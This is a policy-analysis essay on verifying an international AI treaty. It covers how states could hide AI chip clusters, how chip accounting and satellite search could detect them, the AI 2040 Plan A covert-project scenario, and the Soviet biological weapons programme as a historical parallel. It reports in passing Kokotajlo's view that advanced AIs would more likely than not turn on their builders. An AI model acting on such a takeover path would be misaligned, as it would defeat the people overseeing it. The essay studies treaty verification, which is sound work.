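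The test also had to use data centers with known locations, because Clymer could not otherwise have checked the answers. Its results show how well a program recognises ordinary data centers but give little evidence about sites that a government has disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the effects of active concealment as very uncertain. Detection could also be easier than the test suggests, because intelligence agencies have better images than the public and can intercept communications and recruit informants. They may be able to find sites well below 10,000.

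### Counting chips instead of buildings

Searchers can also start from chip production. If they know how many chips manufacturers have made and can account for most of them, the remainder limits how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025. They call the units chips, but their totals match the H100-equivalent totals in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

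| Category | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All leading AI chips | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Smaller or unknown owners | 3.4 million | 17% |
| Placed in an identified facility | about 3 million | 15% |

The last row overlaps with the others because it counts locations instead of owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, with more work, researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million not traced to a named company. That would leave around a million with no known owner, which they offer as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

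A bound of a million chips does not rule out much, since it is ten times the size of the cluster priced in the previous section. It also assumes that a cheating state would use only chips that nobody can trace. But researchers can know which company owns a chip without knowing where it is, and Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings. A government with authority over the owner could move some of these chips to a secret site without changing the ownership table. The number of untraced chips therefore barely limits what the United States could hide, because its companies own most of the world's AI chips. It is a more useful limit for a state whose companies own few.

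A small percentage error in the count can also be larger than a hidden cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Google's own TPU chips is between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The gap between those figures is 14 times the size of a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips add to the problem because the estimates for China in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leave them out.

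Chips in transit are another gap. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, if chips take three months to go from sale to operation. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures that put sales in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents is about two days' sales, so an inspector who finds that many missing might only have found a late delivery.

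The count has also become harder since then. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total computing power grew 2.6 times in a year. Combined with the sales figures, this suggests a total of about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. If researchers can still trace only 78% to a named company, the remainder has grown from 4.5 million to about 7 million. New supply keeps adding to it, as the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

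There is no comparable update for locations. The 15% figure dates from November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and in 2026 Epoch AI still described its coverage as a minority of the world's stock. But Epoch AI set out to document the largest sites from public sources, without inspectors or any legal duty on owners to report. States that joined a treaty would have to declare their chips, which should raise the share quickly. The Plan A scenario in the next section includes an assumption about how much it would rise. Chip accounting would work much better after these declarations, particularly if the treaty also tracked every new chip from the factory. It would work worst for chips that left the factory before tracking began.

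### The military complex in Beijing

After finding a site, inspectors also need to know what it is for. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* summarises a Financial Times report, based on satellite images and information from US officials, about a construction site of roughly 1,500 acres southwest of Beijing. Intelligence officers believe it could be a command bunker for use in a nuclear war.

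Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could also contain a secret data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The complex is about 16 times the area of a large data center campus that Meta has planned in Louisiana, shows signs of underground construction, and has a military purpose that would justify heavy security whatever was inside. But Webster found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, and he describes his review as preliminary and non-specialist.

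Webster adds that a secret programme would try to hide such evidence. That is true, but the lack of evidence should still count, and how much depends on how likely a real data center was to leave visible signs. Suppose an analyst initially gives the AI explanation a 10% chance. Finding no signs lowers that to about 4% if a data center there would have shown them 60% of the time, but only to 9% if it would have shown them 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why pictures of a well-protected site can leave two analysts disagreeing as much as before.

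Chip counts give some independent evidence. A data center the size of Colossus 2 would need the computing power of 1.11 million H100s, about as much as Epoch AI attributed to all Chinese companies together at the end of 2025. China could not have moved that many chips to Beijing without emptying its commercial data centers, unless it had a similar number that nobody had counted. The largest version of Webster's idea is therefore hard to believe for that date. A cluster of 100,000 would have taken only 9% of that stock, and neither the satellite images nor the chip count can rule it out.

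An inspection could settle whether a suspected site holds an AI cluster. But a government would be reluctant to let foreigners into its wartime command post even if the post had nothing to do with AI, so a refusal would prove little. This problem is worse with great powers, which have many large military sites that they would protect anyway. A treaty needs rules for inspecting such sites, which the section on the MIRI draft agreement covers.

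### Whether money lowers the risk

A government can spend money to reduce some physical signs of a cluster, but this creates others. Unusual construction requires additional contractors and equipment. Baker and colleagues note that data centers contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' records could expose a hidden site. Baker proposes monitoring purchases of this equipment, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests using customs data to track important components across borders. More people also learn of the project. If each insider has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year, the total yearly risk is about 15% with 160 insiders and 39% with 500.

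Even a modest yearly risk adds up over a long project. If the chance of discovery is r each year and the years are independent, the chance of discovery within n years is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

If the chance of detecting a cluster is 15% a year, the chance of detecting it is 56% within five years and 80% within ten. All three yearly rates in the table are invented, because nobody has a record of hidden AI clusters from which to estimate real ones.

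| Yearly chance of discovery | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |

Spending more on concealment helps a cheating state only if it lowers the yearly risk of discovery proportionally more than it lengthens the project. If a better-protected site halves that risk from 15% to 7.5% a year but takes six years to finish instead of three, the total chance of discovery falls only from 39% to 37%, so the state has spent more for little extra secrecy and given its rivals three more years.

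The assumption that each year is independent is doubtful. If searchers miss a site this year because their methods cannot detect it, they will probably miss it next year for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the site is undetectable, and that otherwise searchers have a 30% chance of finding it each year. The risk in the first year is still 15%, but the cumulative risk is only 42% after five years and 49% after ten, and it never passes 50%. A state whose site had gone undetected for several years would have good reason to feel safer.

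Other effects raise the risk of detection over time. Searchers can compare new images with old ones, and a vague suspicion one year can lead them to look harder the next. Former employees may talk. The yearly risk is probably also higher during construction and equipment delivery than during routine operation. A constant rate is therefore a simplification, and whether it overstates or understates the risk depends on whether the site is hard to detect or has only escaped detection by luck.

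States searching for a hidden cluster can spend money too. The Federation of American Scientists prices commercial satellite images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so imaging all of it once would cost about $140 million at the lowest price and nearly $3 billion at $300 per square kilometre. The lower figure is about 1% of the estimated $11 billion cost of a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, though the cheapest images may not be sharp enough. A rival great power can easily pay either price, and it already has its own satellites. If both sides spend heavily, the cheating state's spending may only keep its risk of detection from rising.

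Discovery must also come early enough for other states to respond. If a hidden project needs three years to produce what its government wants, only discoveries in those three years count fully towards p in the decision rule. At the invented rate of 15% a year, the chance of discovery in that time is 39%. The higher figures for five and ten years matter mainly for slow projects, or for clusters that a state must keep running and resupplying to get any benefit.

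### Great powers and smaller states

The two great powers have different advantages in hiding a cluster. China can close its territory to aircraft, withhold electricity records and watch the people who work on a secret project, but it cannot keep satellites away, and much of its data center industry is visible in public records. *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP and Strider, a company that sells open-source intelligence, cites a count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. The count comes from a research institute linked to the Chinese government. The report also identifies 856 organisations involved in building the centers, at least 88 of which had documented ties to China's military, its defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. Because these projects were publicly announced, they are better evidence of how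 many outside organisations such construction involves than of how well China can keep a secret.

The United States could hide the chips diverted to a secret cluster more easily than China could, because it has many more chips. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 100,000 would take 0.7% of that. But China could hide the building more easily. American building permits and local legal documents are often public, and 404 Media describes how Epoch AI's researchers combine them with satellite images to map data centers across the country. A secret American project that relied on commercial companies would also have to trust many employees who could talk to journalists.

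A smaller state usually has to import its chips, and probably much of its electrical equipment, which leaves records with foreign suppliers and customs authorities. If it has few other large data centers, a new one also attracts more attention. Its security services may control its own territory tightly, but they have much less power abroad, where the purchases for the project largely happen.

In the invented example from the first section, where a secret cluster cost $20 billion, the break-even detection probability was 48% for the great power and 8% for the smaller state. At a 15% yearly risk of detection, the cumulative chance of discovery would pass the smaller state's break-even point within about six months. It would not pass the great power's until just after four years, so a three-year project would still be worth the risk. If better monitoring doubled the yearly risk to 30%, the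 chance of discovery over three years would rise to 66% and the project would no longer be worth it, whereas quadrupling the price of the cluster had no comparable effect.

The risk of detection can therefore deter a state that can afford to hide a cluster, but only if other governments would punish the violation. If they would do nothing, the great power's break-even probability of detection is 96%, so searchers would need a 66% chance of finding the cluster each year to deter a three-year project. No public evidence suggests that they could achieve this against a determined great power, even for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

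## The covert project in the AI 2040 Plan A scenario

A treaty that cannot rule out a hidden cluster could still deter a great power from building one if the cluster would achieve too little to be worth having. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, makes this case in *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026. Under what the group calls Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people in every way, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

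The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its authors give it or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those authors. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy needs. His objection concerns whether governments would sign, but the scenario also examines the separate question of what happens if a great power signs and then cheats.

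### The deal and the chips it misses

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the deal between two governments that don't trust each other would work. Alexander wrote a small part of the scenario, so he knows it well but is not an independent judge. The governments first take joint control of new chips, and auditors check that every one goes to a licensed customer. They then trace existing chips by looking for large data centers and following manufacturers' sales records. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can see what the other is running. Companies continue training AI there under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same pace.

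Alexander reports that the team expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI had located only 15% from public sources, but Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centers that owners could declare, which makes the higher figure more believable. It is still an estimate of what a competent search would find, since nobody has carried one out.

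The scenario's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by one reader, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The team thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure falls in this range. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which a member of the team notes does not account for later detection.

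The scenario also has a branch in which China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the start of 2029, the whole world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. That total is plausible because reaching it from 20 million at the end of 2025 requires growth by a factor of about 2.15 a year, less than the 2.6 that Li reported for the year to mid-2026.

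The covert project has 0.25% of all computing power, or 0.5% of what the world uses for research. The governments fail to locate 1.5% of chips, which would be 3 million H100-equivalents, and the project uses a sixth of these. The others might be broken, badly recorded or scattered among small owners, or they might belong to a hidden project larger than the one in the scenario.

It is not entirely clear whether Alexander's 1.5% is a share of the world's chips or of China's. He first applies it to all existing chips, but later writes that the United States could be confident of locating 98.5% of China's. If China still held 6% of the world's computing power in 2029, as Epoch AI estimated it did at the end of 2025, it would have 12 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of that would be only 180,000. A covert project of 500,000 would take about 4% of China's stock. The supplement's range is a share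 of the world total, so it allows for a project of that size.

### How slowly a hidden project would advance

China could afford such a project, though the cost would be noticeable. At the prices Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, 500,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $16 billion if built openly. If secrecy multiplies the cost by 2.3, the total rises to $37 billion, or 12% of China's annual military budget, which the state could spread over several years. Newer chips would probably make the same computing power cheaper by 2029.

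The larger drawback is that the cluster could do little research. One reader of the scenario was puzzled that the covert project needs more than ten years to reach superintelligence, when the deal begins only about a year before the race would have produced it. The reader took the branch to imply that superintelligence would arrive around 2044. A member of the team answered that computing power is a key driver of progress, and the covert project has far less of it than the leading companies would have had.

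A simple formula shows how strong this effect has to be. Suppose the speed of research rises with computing power raised to some power a. A project with N H100-equivalents then needs

T = (100,000,000 / N)^a

years to do the research that the whole world would have done in one year with 100 million. If speed were proportional to computing power (a = 1), 500,000 chips would need 200 years. An arrival in 2044, 14 years after the deal takes full effect, implies that a is about 0.5, so that a hundred times as many chips make research only ten times as fast. The table gives results for this value and a higher one.

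| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of all computing | Share of research computing | Years needed, a = 0.5 | Years needed, a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (low end of the supplement's range) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 22 | 77 |
| 500,000 (the scenario's project) | 0.25% | 0.5% | 14 | 41 |
| 1.5 million (the supplement's median) | 0.75% | 1.5% | 8 | 19 |
| 3 million (all unlocated chips) | 1.5% | 3% | 6 | 12 |

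Alexander writes that a project using the whole 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous. In this formula, that requires a to be at least 0.66, which is higher than the value that fits the 2044 date. The team's own model is more elaborate, so the mismatch does not show an error in it. The table shows how much the timetable depends on the project's size. The scenario's covert project is a third of the team's median estimate, and at a = 0.5 a project of median size would finish in 8 years instead of 14.

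The deal's starting date matters just as much. The team considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI systems have taken over most of the programming in AI research. If the remaining work would have taken the leaders three months instead of a year, the covert project would need about three and a half years instead of 14, and the deal would lose most of the protection that this slowness provides.

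A cluster of this size would be small compared with the rest of the world's computing power in 2029, but it would have about 30% of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. In about two months, it could perform 10^27 operations, the highest training limit in the draft treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, so it could easily break any of those limits. The team claims that breaking a limit once would not be enough, because reaching superintelligence takes a long series of experiments and training runs.

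That claim also depends on keeping the declared AI systems out of the covert project's hands. In the scenario, declared projects reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and then pause. The same reader asked why the covert project wouldn't start from there and finish only the last step. Projects can publish research without publishing their trained models, and Alexander describes data centers so secure that copying a model out over the network would take decades. But these defenses would have to work against the host government, which has more ways to get at a model than an ordinary thief. Foreign auditors on the site would make it harder for the government to take a model, but if it succeeded, the covert project would skip much of the work that the 14-year estimate assumes.

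### Cheating by the United States

The covert project in the scenario is Chinese by design. Alexander explains that America in the scenario makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own incentives, including by trying to thwart it. Readers can therefore learn much more from the scenario about whether China would cheat than about whether the United States would.

An American covert project would probably have more computing power than a Chinese one. If American companies still held 71% of the world's AI computing power in 2029, hiding 1.5% of their stock would provide about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with 180,000 for the same percentage of China's. At a = 0.5, the American project would need about 7 years and the Chinese one about 24. A rule that allows each side the same percentage of error therefore gives the United States a much better chance of cheating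 successfully. China might reasonably ask for a stricter accounting of American chips than of its own.

### Slow projects have longer to be caught

The capability penalty raises the risk of detection, because a slower project has to stay secret for longer. At the invented detection rate of 15% a year used earlier, a project has a 90% chance of being discovered within 14 years. That chance is about 50% in the earlier example where half of all sites can never be detected.

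The team also expects detection to improve. One member writes that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and new ways of monitoring AI systems without exposing private data would make the governments very confident that no covert project existed. The member is less sure about detection without these technologies, but still thinks the governments would very likely find a project of this size. A treaty signed today could not rely on the lie detectors, because they are a forecast.

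A covert project succeeds only if it stays hidden and advances fast enough. The team puts the chance of both below 10% in this branch and concludes that cheating would not be worth it. That conclusion depends on the stakes. For the great power in the earlier example, which values success at $500 billion, a 10% chance of success is worth $50 billion, so cheating would still be worth the $37 billion cost if nobody would punish the violation.

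Even a small chance of punishment changes this. If discovery costs the great power $500 billion, a 3% chance of being caught and punished is enough to make the project not worthwhile. In the original example, inspectors had to catch nearly half of all violations to have the same effect. But this result holds only if the value of success is limited. If the government values success at $5 trillion, perhaps because it expects superintelligence to settle its rivalry for good, a 10% chance of success is worth $500 billion and the required probability of punishment rises to about 93%.

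One reader argued that China would win whatever happened to its covert project, because the deal would slow the United States down. That gives China a reason to sign the deal but not to cheat on it, since the United States would slow down even if China complied. The gain from cheating is only the extra advantage China would get from the hidden cluster.

The deal might also end before the project does. Friedman cites Plan A's own estimate of a 48% chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant annual risk, that chance would reach 60% over 14 years. A government that expects the deal to fail might keep a hidden cluster as insurance, even if it could not win with that cluster alone. The cluster would be worth little if every declared data center survived the collapse, but Plan A calls for destroying some of them, which would make the hidden one more valuable.

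### Leaked algorithms and worn-out chips

A more efficient algorithm makes every hidden chip more valuable. Plan A requires companies to publish nearly all their AI research, so a covert project could read about almost every advance. The team accepts this and tries to limit the damage by having progress come mainly from more chips, while regulators hold back the search for better algorithms. A covert project could still use the published methods, but it would lack the hundred million chips that run them.

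The hidden project's progress depends on how fast published algorithms improve. If they became twice as efficient every year, 500,000 hidden chips would match the world's entire 2029 research computing in about 8 years. This would take 5 years if efficiency tripled annually, 13 if it grew 1.5 times a year, and 29 if it grew 1.2 times a year. These rates are invented, but they show why a treaty that controlled chips but not algorithms would lose its effect within a few years. Declared projects would benefit from the same improvements and stay ahead, but the hidden project would be just as dangerous.

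Several commenters on the AI Futures Project's launch post doubt that regulators could hold back algorithmic progress. One imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a seemingly minor improvement. Other companies copy the method before officials understand it, and political leaders have too many other disputes to make this one a priority. The commenter thinks such regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most. Another reports that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, said on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation, because publication alone would not discourage companies enough. A third is less worried, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, many published advances would help a hidden project much less than they helped the companies that made them.

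One commenter would go further and punish researchers for spreading new methods, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Smaller states would lack the algorithm, so the rule would deter them more than it would deter the two governments that signed the deal.

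If AI came to need very little hardware, a covert project would no longer be slow enough to deter anyone. Alexander expects that AI systems which now need a city-sized data center may eventually need no more than a university's equipment, and that no government could then verify what others were doing. This is one reason he gives for completing the plan within a few decades. A reader of the supplement argues that the danger could come sooner. On one very uncertain estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly what one H100 can do. If an algorithm as efficient as the brain existed, a covert project of the median size could run the equivalent of more than a million people, each potentially working much faster than a human.

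Wear would shrink a covert project's stock of chips over time. A commenter under the launch post believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and doesn't recall the supplement discussing this. Replacements would be hard to get because both governments would be tracking every new chip. If chips fail at a constant rate and last five years on average, a project that begins with 500,000 would have about 184,000 after five years and about 30,000 after 14.

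With a = 0.5, the total research such a project can ever do equals ten years of work at its original speed. It needs 14 years' worth, so it never finishes. A project that starts with 1.5 million chips finishes in 17 years instead of 8, and one with 3 million in 9 years instead of 6. If chips last ten years on average, the 500,000-chip project finishes after about 24 years. A state could also stockpile spares, but these would add to the number of chips it had to hide at the start.

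Better algorithms can outweigh this loss. With chips that last five years on average, the project loses about 18% of its remaining chips each year, but its effective computing power still grows if algorithms improve by more than about 22% a year. Chip wear therefore protects a treaty only if regulators also slow algorithmic progress considerably.

### Would either great power try?

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post is less worried about covert projects than the team is. The commenter argues that governments with enough political will for Plan A, or for a stricter plan that destroys the advanced chip industry, would be too frightened of AI to build it secretly. If either great power tried anyway under the stricter plan, the commenter thinks spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering the project, and the other side would very likely bomb it. The commenter sees no other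 state that could attempt a project with 100,000 hidden chips.

Even governments that fear AI have an incentive to cheat. If both governments think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower ceiling, but each would still gain an advantage over the other by exceeding it, as with a fishing quota. At the best common ceiling, the benefit of slightly more capable AI just balances the added risk, so a small violation does the cheating state almost no net harm and also gives it an edge over its rival.

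The reply is convincing about the incentive to cheat before costs are counted, but it leaves out the concealment penalty. Exceeding the ceiling slightly gives only a small edge, and the state would still have to pay for a secret cluster and risk punishment. Exceeding it by a lot gives a larger edge but brings back the danger that persuaded both governments to sign. Kokotajlo thinks that, under current conditions, advanced AIs would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. A government that shared this view would see much less value in winning. The commenter also suggests that countries sometimes keep their promises out of honour even when cheating would benefit them, and the person replying agrees that honour and transparency affect whether a treaty holds.

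The commenter's 70% is a guess and gives no time period. It works out to a yearly risk of 8% over a 14-year project, or 33% over three years. In both cases the total of 70% exceeds the 48% at which the great power in the earlier example would stop cheating. But the 48% assumed a heavy punishment, and a 70% chance of discovery would not deter the great power if its rival did nothing. The commenter's argument therefore relies heavily on the bombing, which would require a government willing to attack another nuclear power.

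The claim about other states is too strong if it refers only to the number of chips, because the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates should soon hold about 250,000. But hiding 100,000 of those would mean moving or concealing 40% of a well-known stock that the United States supplied.

The team has not settled how dangerous covert projects are. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, writes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario, that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. He lists them among the topics where more research could easily improve the analysis. The estimates of 14 years and a 10% chance of success are therefore one group's best guess, and some members would have given different estimates on their own.

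### More permitted computing makes hidden chips less valuable

The capability penalty depends on how much computing power everyone else has. Kokotajlo expects the world's total to grow tenfold or even a hundredfold while the deal holds, which would make the same hidden cluster steadily less important. If governments destroyed chips instead, the cluster would become more important. The table gives the computing power of a hidden cluster as a percentage of what a treaty permits for research.

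| Permitted research computing, in H100-equivalents | Hidden cluster of 100,000 | Hidden cluster of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 100 million (the scenario in 2029) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 million | 1% | 5% |
| 1 million | 10% | 50% |

The commenter who doubts that covert projects are a serious threat would rather have both powers destroy a large part of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the deal failed, rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate another deal. The commenter also trusts governments more to control factories than to control ideas.

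A member of the AI Futures Project said that a world without a chip industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden chips would be more valuable in it. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage in Plan A. Without a chip industry, the same project might spend the 2030s making its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient, and by 2040 be a few years from automating AI research while everyone else was still negotiating. The member did not think it was obvious which world would be safer.

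This example is weaker because chips wear out. If they last five years on average and no factories replace the ones that fail, 100,000 chips in 2030 would fall to about 13,500 by 2040. Government-permitted chips would fail too, so the hidden cluster might keep its relative position, but it would have much less computing power for experiments. Algorithms would have to become more than seven times as efficient to make up for the loss.

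Plan A makes a covert project less likely to succeed, but the commenter also thinks that a project that did build a very capable AI could do more damage in Plan A. Plan A's world is full of data centers, robots and automated factories, and a government could put its secret AI in charge of those it controls. Without them, the government would first have to build an industrial base, which other states would probably notice and attack.

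Large amounts of permitted computing create another danger if the deal collapses. Larsen cites Tom Davidson's objection that the additional chips would be like dry tinder, because companies could quickly turn them to the research that the deal had restricted. Plan A would therefore destroy the data centers built since the deal began, so that the race would restart with roughly the computing power that existed before it. If Kokotajlo's growth estimate is right, this would also make any hidden cluster ten to a hundred times larger relative to the remaining computing power. A cluster of 500,000 chips would return to only about 0.5% of research computing. Under a treaty that had already reduced the world to a million chips, the same cluster would be half as powerful as everything else combined.

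The limit on permitted chips affects which states could gain much by hiding a cluster. In Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips amount to a thousandth of the world's research computing, so a rich smaller state could break the deal but would gain little. If only a million chips were permitted, the same hidden chips would give that state a tenth as much computing power as all the declared projects combined. A stricter limit would therefore require a more thorough search for hidden chips, including in states that Plan A could treat as minor.

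## The Soviet biological weapons programme: a great power that paid for secrecy

The covert project in Plan A is hypothetical, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in breach of a treaty. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans weapons made from germs and toxins, and expanded its biological weapons programme anyway.

The United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, and that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972, and it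 took effect in March 1975.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision less exactly, to between 1969 and 1971. He also reports the recollections of Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, who said that the military command considered closing it in the late 1960s because it had achieved so little, and that many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. If Domaradskij is right, poor results came closer to ending the programme than its cost did.

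### Biopreparat and the size of the programme

The expansion relied on Biopreparat, which the government set up in the early 1970s, officially to make drugs and vaccines. It secretly answered to the Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate, which ran the weapons programme. The cover was convincing partly because much of the civilian work was real. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, the organisation was responsible for most Soviet biotechnology production by the 1980s, and roughly half its staff worked on cures and antidotes. Some of the money spent on the cover therefore bought things the country needed anyway, which would have lowered the extra cost of secrecy.

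*Biological Weapons*, a US government report, calls the Soviet programme the largest of its kind in the world. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* counts about fifty research and production centres that worked wholly or partly on it. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities and a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

The number of staff is less certain. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told the US Congress that more than 60,000 people worked on biological weapons in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that he was responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities (Alibek 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives higher figures of about 70,000 people in total and 40,000 at Biopreparat, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. Its total also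 comes from Alibek, so the two accounts do not confirm each other. Both may also include people who spent much of their time on civilian medicine.

The budget is harder still to establish. CISSM's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, puts spending at "billions of rubles and hard currency". Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, put the 1989 defence budget at 77.3 billion roubles, and Western analysts thought the true figure was higher. If the programme cost, for illustration, 10 billion roubles over twenty years, or 500 million a year, it would have taken about 0.6% of that official budget. Even three times as much spending would have stayed below 2%. A hidden cluster at $11 billion would cost 1.1% of one year's American military budget, or 3.5% of China's. The Soviet government therefore probably spent a share of its military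 budget that either great power could match today, and it did so for about two decades.

### How the secret came out

The table measures each event from March 1975, when the convention took effect.

| Date | Event | What other governments learned | Time under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | Anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk | A military laboratory might be responsible, but they had no proof | 4 years |
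| October 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik defects to Britain | Biopreparat was the cover for a huge weapons programme | 14½ years |
| May 1990 | Britain and the United States protest in private | Little, because Soviet leaders denied everything | 15 years |
| January 1991 | British and American experts visit Soviet sites | Further grounds for suspicion | 16 years |
| Early 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin admits the programme | Official confirmation | 17 years |
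| Autumn 1992 | Alibek defects to the United States | How the programme worked, from one of its senior managers | 17½ years |

The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but a military biological facility stood just upwind of the neighbourhood where people fell ill. Zilinskas attributes the outbreak to spores that escaped from the facility and drifted over part of the city and six villages beyond it.

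Some Russian officials disputed this long after the Soviet collapse. Alibek's testimony reproduces a 1998 interview with General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a former head of the 15th Directorate. Yevstigneyev pointed out that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax, and that people became ill 50 kilometres away while nobody on the base did. He suggested that infected cattle carcasses burned at a brick factory could have spread the spores, though his own computer analysis pointed to sabotage meant to discredit the facility. The wind could explain why people fell ill far away but not on the base. The four strains are harder to explain if a single bomb exploded, but a plant that handled several strains could have released them together.

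For ten years the meat story left enough doubt to protect the programme, and Western intelligence was not good enough to remove that doubt. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the historians' judgement that American intelligence on the programme was meagre and often dubious in the 1970s, and only slightly better in the 1980s. The programme continued even after the United States openly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, as the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* did in the mid-1980s.

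Pasechnik could say much more, because he had run one of Biopreparat's main institutes. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, traces what happened next using internal Soviet papers. Pasechnik told the British how large the programme was and that it used genetic engineering, and Britain shared this with the United States. President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta about five weeks later but did not raise the subject. The two leaders had the future of Germany to discuss, and Gorbachev was losing power at home.

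The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990, according to Hoffman. Leitenberg places it in mid-March, but Hoffman's date fits better with the letter about the programme that Gorbachev received on 15 May. By Leitenberg's count, senior American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times over the next fourteen months to close the programme. In August 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." The experts who visited Soviet sites the following January left more suspicious. Alibek later confirmed that the programme was still running during the 1991 inspections and that Soviet officials hid what evidence they could.

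Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, under American pressure, and ordered its closure. Alibek defected that autumn, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), so his evidence came after the admission. It still mattered, because Yeltsin had left the same military officials in charge, and Britain and the United States concluded that the programme was continuing in September. Russia then promised them access to its military biological sites, but talks on arranging it collapsed in 1996. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew the admission and claimed that the Soviet programme had only ever been defensive.

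Lack of money weakened the civilian side of the programme soon after the Soviet collapse. Issues in Science and Technology reports that Yeltsin's order and the failing economy led to severe budget cuts. One of the main research centres lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996. The Soviet Union had kept funding the programme through years of suspicion and protest, but Russia in the 1990s could no longer afford much of it. The effect of poverty is hard to separate from that of Yeltsin's order, but the timing fits the view that cost restrains a state mainly when it cannot pay.

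The violation brought little punishment. Foreign governments instead helped pay former weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The main centre for this work had spent nearly $190 million by 1999, although most of its grants went to nuclear and missile specialists. The funding was a sensible way to stop scientists selling their skills abroad, and punishing the new Russian government for Soviet decisions might have achieved nothing. But a government deciding whether to cheat could conclude from this case that L, the loss if caught, may be close to zero.

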